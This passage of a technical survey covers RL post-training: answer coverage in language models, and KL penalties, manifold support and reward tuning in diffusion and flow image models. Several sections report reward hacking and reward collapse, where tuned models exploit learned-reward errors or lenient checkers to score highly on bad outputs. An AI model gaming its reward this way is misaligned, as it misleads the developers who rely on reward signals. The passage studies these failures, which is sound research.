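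| Tuned model | Both models succeed | Only the tuned model succeeds | Only the starting model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Newly solved problems make up only 2% of the ProRL model's successes, and less for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. They make up 10% for OLMo-2, but it was tested with so few attempts that the starting model may have been able to solve many of these problems with more. Chance also contributes to both gains and losses. If two models each have a success rate of 1/k on a problem, there is a 23% chance that only the second solves it in k attempts and a 23% chance that only the first does. The imbalance between gains and losses is therefore more meaningful than either count alone.

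The starting models in these comparisons thus covered nearly all of the answers when given thousands of attempts. For example, ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-colouring problems in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. However, on three puzzle tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts tested.

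Learning from another model's solutions extends coverage more readily than ordinary RLVR, which can reinforce only what the model samples, because supervised training can raise the probability of solutions the model would never have sampled. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues compared supervised training and DAPO on the same starting model and dataset. On Minerva, DAPO led 41% to 36% with one attempt. With 256 attempts, supervised training reached 67%, compared with 63% for the starting model and 55% for DAPO.

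### Experiments that vary the initial coverage

Comparisons of finished models cannot show whether poor initial coverage caused the lack of new answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026) changed the coverage directly, using supervised training to make a correct answer more likely in one copy of a model and almost impossible in another. It then applied the same reinforcement learning to each copy. One experiment used a single AIME problem and a 7-billion-parameter model. An outcome reward checked the final answer, while a denser reward also gave credit for five intermediate steps. The table shows success rates over 128 samples.

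| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After outcome reward | After denser reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A denser reward also helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the string task described earlier, raising its success rate from 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the outcome reward. These results show that a denser reward can make better use of weak coverage, but they do not support the paper's stronger conclusion that sufficiently dense rewards can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model. Success rates of 0.5% and 3.9% are low but hardly vanishing, since 200 attempts at the lower rate would produce one success on average. In the table, the model that started at zero, and so had almost no coverage, stayed there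 even with the denser reward, though it did learn some of the intermediate steps.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates knowing the steps of a solution from being able to combine them. The tasks use two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, modulo 10. Each problem requires two to four operations in sequence. Qu trained three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly, then gave some copies 100 examples of combinations. The table shows success on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the later results averaged over three runs.

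| Model | Combination examples | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% | 7.3% | 32.2% |

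The two Qwen models knew both operations but never improved without examples of combinations. Gemma learned despite a pass@64 of zero on the new problems, but Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there is a 64% chance of seeing no success in the 9,600 attempts on the new problems. The zero pass@64 was therefore compatible with enough coverage to start learning.

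The large increases in pass@64 also contradict the strongest version of the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent. With 100 examples, Qwen3's pass@64, its rate of success within 64 attempts, rose from 18% to 48%. What it learned from rewards on a few training problems carried over to others. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem it almost never gets right if it sometimes succeeds on similar ones. Qu also cites earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine functions they had learned only separately.

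The theory in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu is consistent with this dependence on the starting rate. If a base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of outcome rewards needed to reduce the error to ε grows as 1/α + 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how well the features separate the tokens. The 1/α term is about 26 for a model that starts out correct 3.9% of the time, and 21,000 for one that starts out correct once in 21,000 responses.

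Malladi and colleagues tested whether better coverage before reinforcement learning leads to better results afterwards. They trained the OLMo-3 model with either standard supervised training or TailSFT, their filtering method. TailSFT improved pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. In five comparisons, both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the TailSFT version had higher single-attempt accuracy in all five, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In one coding comparison, the TailSFT version rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, while the standard version rose from 53.0% to 69.6%. This is stronger evidence that better coverage helps than a correlation between existing models, although TailSFT may also change other properties of the model.

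They also propose a diagnostic, the coverage ratio, for deciding when to use TailSFT. It uses only problems where the base model's pass@16 is between 5% and 95%. For each, it converts single-attempt accuracy p into a predicted pass@16 with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^16. The ratio is the sum of the decreases in this prediction after standard supervised training, divided by the sum of the increases. A value above 1 means training lost more coverage than it gained. The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 settings. TailSFT improved coverage in ten of those and left it essentially unchanged in the other. The diagnostic takes little computation, but its predictive value is hard to judge because TailSFT helped in most settings anyway. The finding that standard supervised training so often reduces coverage is perhaps more important, because the supervised model usually serves as the reference model in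 the next stage.

### Preference data from other models

Many of the theorems also assume that both responses in each preference pair come from π_ref, which is not true of the standard TL;DR preferences. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that fitting a reward model requires only labelled pairs, from any model, but the guarantee still depends on how well those pairs cover the tuned policy.

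Wu and colleagues' perplexity figures give some idea of how different two models' responses can be. On AIME 2024 problems that neither ProRL nor its starting model solved, the starting model's perplexity was 1.82 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 8.76 on Claude Sonnet 4's. The first figure is probably lower because the starting model was trained on R1's outputs. The second corresponds to an average probability of about one in nine per token, so the starting model would be extremely unlikely to write a long solution in Sonnet's style. Preference data from Sonnet could still contain information about good reasoning, but would probably include few responses like those the starting model or its tuned version would write.

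A developer can check for this mismatch by comparing the reference model's perplexity on the stored responses with its perplexity on its own samples. A large gap shows that the assumption fails, but a small gap does not prove that it holds, because the dataset could contain only one of the many kinds of response that the reference model is likely to produce.

### Different prompts and imperfect rewards

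Another assumption is that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use. Reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly violates this assumption if people then use the model for other tasks. The August 2026 study gives an extreme example with random rewards. Training an OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from about 65% to 62%. With 10,000 varied prompts, performance collapsed on both tests and on instruction following. The damage from bad rewards depended heavily on the prompts, so an average over one mixture of prompts can be a poor predictor of the average over another.

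The last assumption is that the reward model has a small mean squared error under π_ref. For human preferences, this error is hard to measure because nobody observes the true reward. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can miss it. If a reward model halves every true reward gap, it still predicts the more popular response in every pair, so it is as accurate as a perfect model. But tuning with it has the same effect as doubling β. Detecting this error requires knowing how often people choose each response, which takes several judgements of the same pair or a careful comparison of predicted probabilities with choices across many pairs.

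Automatic checks don't require estimating human preferences, but they can accept wrong answers or bad reasoning. Suppose a checker accepts one in 10,000 wrong responses and makes no other mistakes. On a problem the model never solves, the checker's root mean squared error is only 0.01. But the checker has a 56% chance of accepting at least one of 8,192 attempts, so the model may appear able to solve the problem. If C were 3 × 10^11, as in the rough conversion for SimpleRL, the change-of-distribution inequality would allow an average error of more than 5,000 under the tuned policy, although the largest possible error is 1.

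## How well image models meet the assumptions

Softmax language models have the same support, so their difficulty is the size of the density ratio. Image models may not even share support. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Such a surface has zero volume in the space of all possible images, and the surfaces for two models may not intersect at all.

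### How many dimensions images have

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for believing the hypothesis. Random pixel values almost never form a recognisable picture, and small changes in brightness or contrast connect each natural image to others like it.

They estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. If images fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows as r^d, so d can be calculated from the growth rate. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, they obtained estimates of only 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. To check the method, they applied it to images from a generator with ten free inputs and got about 10.

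That check provides little evidence about higher dimensions. On a 43-dimensional surface, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2^43, or about 9 trillion, times as many images. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) notes that the estimator underestimates the dimension when the dataset is too small. Estimators also disagree on simple data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to pictures of a sculpted face that vary only in lighting and two camera angles. The expected answer was 3, and the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26.

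Diffusion models suggest a much higher dimension. A network that predicts noise can detect noise that pushes an image off the surface, but not noise that moves it along the surface, so its squared error roughly counts the surface's dimensions. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, applied this idea to cat pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. At low noise, the count included most of the model's 16,384 latent dimensions, and at high noise it fell to about zero. An imperfect network's additional errors inflate the count, so this method probably overestimates the dimension, whereas counting neighbours underestimates it.

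The distribution of images may not have the same number of dimensions everywhere. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output the log probability of small ImageNet pictures. Around some images the distribution had full dimension, while around others it had few dimensions even at scales finer than the rounding of pixel values. They regard this as evidence against the manifold hypothesis. It seems safest to treat a thin surface as an idealisation that fits some images better than others.

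### Similar images without overlap

If the idealisation holds, a change too small to see can destroy overlap. Suppose every image from a reference model has an average brightness of exactly 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tuned model produces the same images with 0.001 added to each of their 150,528 pixel values. That shift is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Every tuned image now has an average brightness of 0.501, so the two models have no image in common, their distributions are mutually singular, and the density ratio does not exist. Yet any smooth reward model would give an image and its shifted version nearly the same score.

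The usual reply is that diffusion models work with noisy images. Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density, so the ratio is defined again. In this example, adding noise with standard deviation s to each pixel value gives a KL of 0.1505/(2s²) and a coefficient C of exp(0.1505/s²).

| Noise per pixel value | KL (nats) | Average coefficient C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite |
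| 0.01 | 753 | 10^654 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 3.4 million |
| 1 | 0.075 | 1.16 |

At a noise level of 0.1, the grain is plainly visible and C is still in the millions. Adding noise therefore makes the theory well defined, but it doesn't provide good coverage of the clean images people see.

*Energy Discrepancies* (2023) notes that data on a lower-dimensional surface have no log density to learn. A model that assigns a density to every image can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating around the surface, without learning how common the different images on it are. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) calls this manifold overfitting. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that diffusion models can nevertheless learn distributions on low-dimensional sets.

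A second reply is that the exact tilt has the same support as the reference model, so it stays on the same surface, whatever the dimension. Uehara and colleagues use this to explain why a vanishing KL penalty differs from no penalty. As β approaches zero, the tilt concentrates on the highest-reward image that the reference model can produce. When β is exactly zero, the best policy produces the highest-reward image of any kind, which may be an unnatural one that scores highly because of an error in the learned reward.

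But training changes a network's weights, and almost any change moves the surface slightly. The returned policy is then not an exact tilt, so the guarantee does not apply. Flow models can avoid mutual singularity. A flow with a smooth velocity, followed exactly, is an invertible map from Gaussian noise, so it gives every image a positive density, much as a softmax gives every token a positive probability. Two such flows cannot be mutually singular, but their density ratios can still be as extreme as those in the second row of the table.

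### Rewards rise and variety falls

The first experiments with reinforcement learning on diffusion models showed such departures. Black and colleagues' denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), from 2023, treats each denoising step as an action and trains the model to increase rewards such as a predicted aesthetic score, with no KL penalty. Uehara and colleagues describe "reward collapse" in methods of this kind, where the tuned models produce nearly identical images that score well on the learned reward but look unrealistic.

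The same tension persists in current flow models. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned the open model FLUX.dev with Flow-GRPO, which generates several images per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. They measured diversity by generating 100 images for each of 85 prompts and comparing them using features from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The last column gives the Vendi Score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of image per prompt.

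| Model | PickScore | DINO diversity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.dev | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

The KL penalty restored 44% of the lost DINO diversity but removed 59% of the gain in PickScore. The last two rows show the paper's own method, which adds a bonus when the random noise at each step changes the image's perceptual features. It beat the KL penalty on both measures, but the comparison used only one KL weight and several weights for the bonus.

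A model can lose diversity without exploiting the reward. Without the KL penalty, the tuned model also improved on preference models not used in training, and its ImageReward score rose from 1.09 to 1.38. An exact tilt can also reduce diversity if raters actually prefer a few kinds of image.

Tan and colleagues also explain why an entropy bonus, which developers often use to keep language models' outputs varied, fails for flow samplers. Each step of a flow sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, and training changes only the mean, so the entropy of each step cannot change. Even a sampler that steered every path towards the same picture would have the same entropy per step as the original. The path KL remains informative because it changes with the mean.

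Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned and reference models' velocities, and reports that this increases diversity but lowers scores for human preference and for matching the prompt. In *GARDO*, training on a reward for legible text reduced image quality. An ordinary KL penalty prevented this but slowed learning, so GARDO applies the penalty only where the reward is uncertain. By contrast, *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports no such drawback when training the 9-billion-parameter FLUX2-klein on several rewards at once. A penalty of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking and improved the final result on GenEval2, a test of whether images match their prompts, without lowering any individual reward.

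The tilts developers aim for can be extreme. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on ImageReward multiplied by 100 to 1,000, which is equivalent to a β of 0.01 to 0.001. A reward difference of 0.1 between two images then changes their odds in the exact tilt by a factor of 22,000 to 10^43. They plot quality against diversity for the trained models, which may not have reached those tilts.

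### Errors that better coverage would not fix

Some reward errors involve images that the reference model may produce often. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a 1-billion-parameter model that generates images as sequences of tokens. With the preference model HPS as the reward, colours became oversaturated, and other quality measures collapsed after about 1,200 training steps. Rewards for including the right objects led to simpler and less varied scenes. Every reward they tried also left structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets.

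They then tested the reward models directly on 202 pairs of images, one faulty and one faultless. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 53% of pairs, indistinguishable from chance, and the eight existing rewards ranged from 39% to 68%. If the reference model already produces such faults, this is a failure of realisability more than of overlap, and more data from that model would not fix it. A detector built from about 200 example images reached 80%, and adding it to the HPS reward raised realism on WISE, an image-generation benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58.

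However, the original model's realism score on the same benchmark was 0.36, so even training on HPS alone appeared to improve realism. Either the benchmark doesn't measure some of the faults that Hong and colleagues describe, or training fixed more problems than it caused.

### Tilting the noise instead of the images

Few-step generators make images in one to four network evaluations, usually by imitating a slower diffusion model. Many map the starting noise z to an image g(z) with no further randomness. One can therefore leave the generator alone and change the noise. Writing β explicitly again, let

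q*(z) = q(z) exp(r(g(z))/β) / Z,

where q is the usual Gaussian distribution. For any function f of the image,

E_q*[f(g(z))] = E_q[exp(r(g(z))/β) f(g(z))]/Z = E_π*[f(x)],

so the tilted noise produces exactly the tilted images. This is the opposite extreme from a memoryless sampler.

Even if training learns q* badly, every output is an image that g can produce, and any noise distribution with a density gives an image distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to the original. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) add in *Noise Hypernetworks* that the KL between image distributions, which nobody can compute directly, is at most the KL between noise distributions. For the exact tilt the two are equal, because the density ratio of the noise depends only on the image. The coverage coefficients C and C∞ are also the same for noise and images in that case, so this approach guarantees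 shared support but does not lower the coefficients when the tilt is strong.

Developers also approximate the noise KL. Eyring and colleagues train a network that adds a correction to the noise, and penalise half the correction's squared length. They prove that this penalty approximates the KL accurately when the correction changes slowly with the noise, but the error can add up over many dimensions. If the correction shrinks each of 16,384 noise values by 10%, the penalty is 82 nats but the true KL is 170.

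Staying on the surface does not guarantee normal-looking images either. Gaussian noise with 16,384 coordinates nearly always has a length close to 128. Noise half that long is also in the support, but the generator has almost certainly never received any, so the resulting image could be poor.

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares learning a tilted noise distribution with tuning the generator directly by Flow-GRPO, using an aesthetic score and small file size as rewards. With four steps, Flow-GRPO raised both rewards but substantially reduced ImageReward and image diversity, which the learned noise preserved better. With one step, Flow-GRPO made little or no progress. Choosing the best of 32 images raised the aesthetic score of the one-step model SD-Turbo from 6.09 to 6.57, but took 44 times as much computation per image. The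 learned noise achieved similar rewards with a small fraction of that computation.

Direct tuning can still work with a different target. Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026), in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, train towards a mixture of two tilts, one of the reference model and one of the current model. On GenEval, an earlier test of prompt matching, this raised the score of the one-step generator SANA Sprint from 0.73 to 0.80. Even with the reference model in the mixture, the result can still end up far from the ordinary tilt. In the three-output example with β = 0.2, an equal mixture settles at a distribution that gives the rare output 51% of the probability, compared with 6.6% under the ordinary tilt.

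### What developers can test

| Assumption | Possible test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small path KL | Compare drifts along sampled paths | Effects of deploying the model with different noise |
| Accurate reward on tuned images | Ask people to judge samples | Errors on images too rare to sample |
| Preserved diversity | Compare features of many images per prompt | Differences that the features ignore |
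| Shared support for clean images | None, but true by construction for tilted noise | Whether the shared images look natural |
| Bounded density ratio | None for the largest ratio | Rare images with extreme ratios |

The path KL is the most direct of these tests because it is an upper bound on the image KL, but many papers report proxies instead. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) plots reward against the drift in each transition and against perceptual diversity. It also treats a rise in CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, as evidence that gains on GenEval did not come from reward hacking. A human check would be more convincing, since an image can match its prompt and still contain a duplicated limb.

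Diversity scores can make coverage look much better than it is in the sense the theorems require. If the Vendi Scores for FLUX.dev meant that the model went from 5.14 equally common kinds of image to 2.82 of the same kinds, the density ratio over kinds would be only 1.8. This is similar to coverage of answers in language models. The ratio over exact images could be many orders of magnitude larger, as in the Gaussian example.

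Estimating that ratio would require very precise log probabilities. Guth and colleagues found that networks trained on separate sets of photographs gave nearly identical log probabilities, which suggests that a developer could estimate the ratio by training one network for each image model and subtracting their log probabilities. But a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values, so an error of 0.001 bits per value changes the estimated ratio by a factor of about 5,000.

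With text, a developer can compute the log ratio of any given response exactly, but many important responses are too rare to appear in a sample. With diffusion models, images are easy to sample, but the ratio for a given image is hard to compute and may not exist, even when the two models' images look the same. This difference depends more on how the output is represented than on whether it is text or an image. Janus-Pro generates images as tokens, so the log ratio of any token sequence is as easy to compute as it is for text, but many important sequences are again too rare to appear in a sample.
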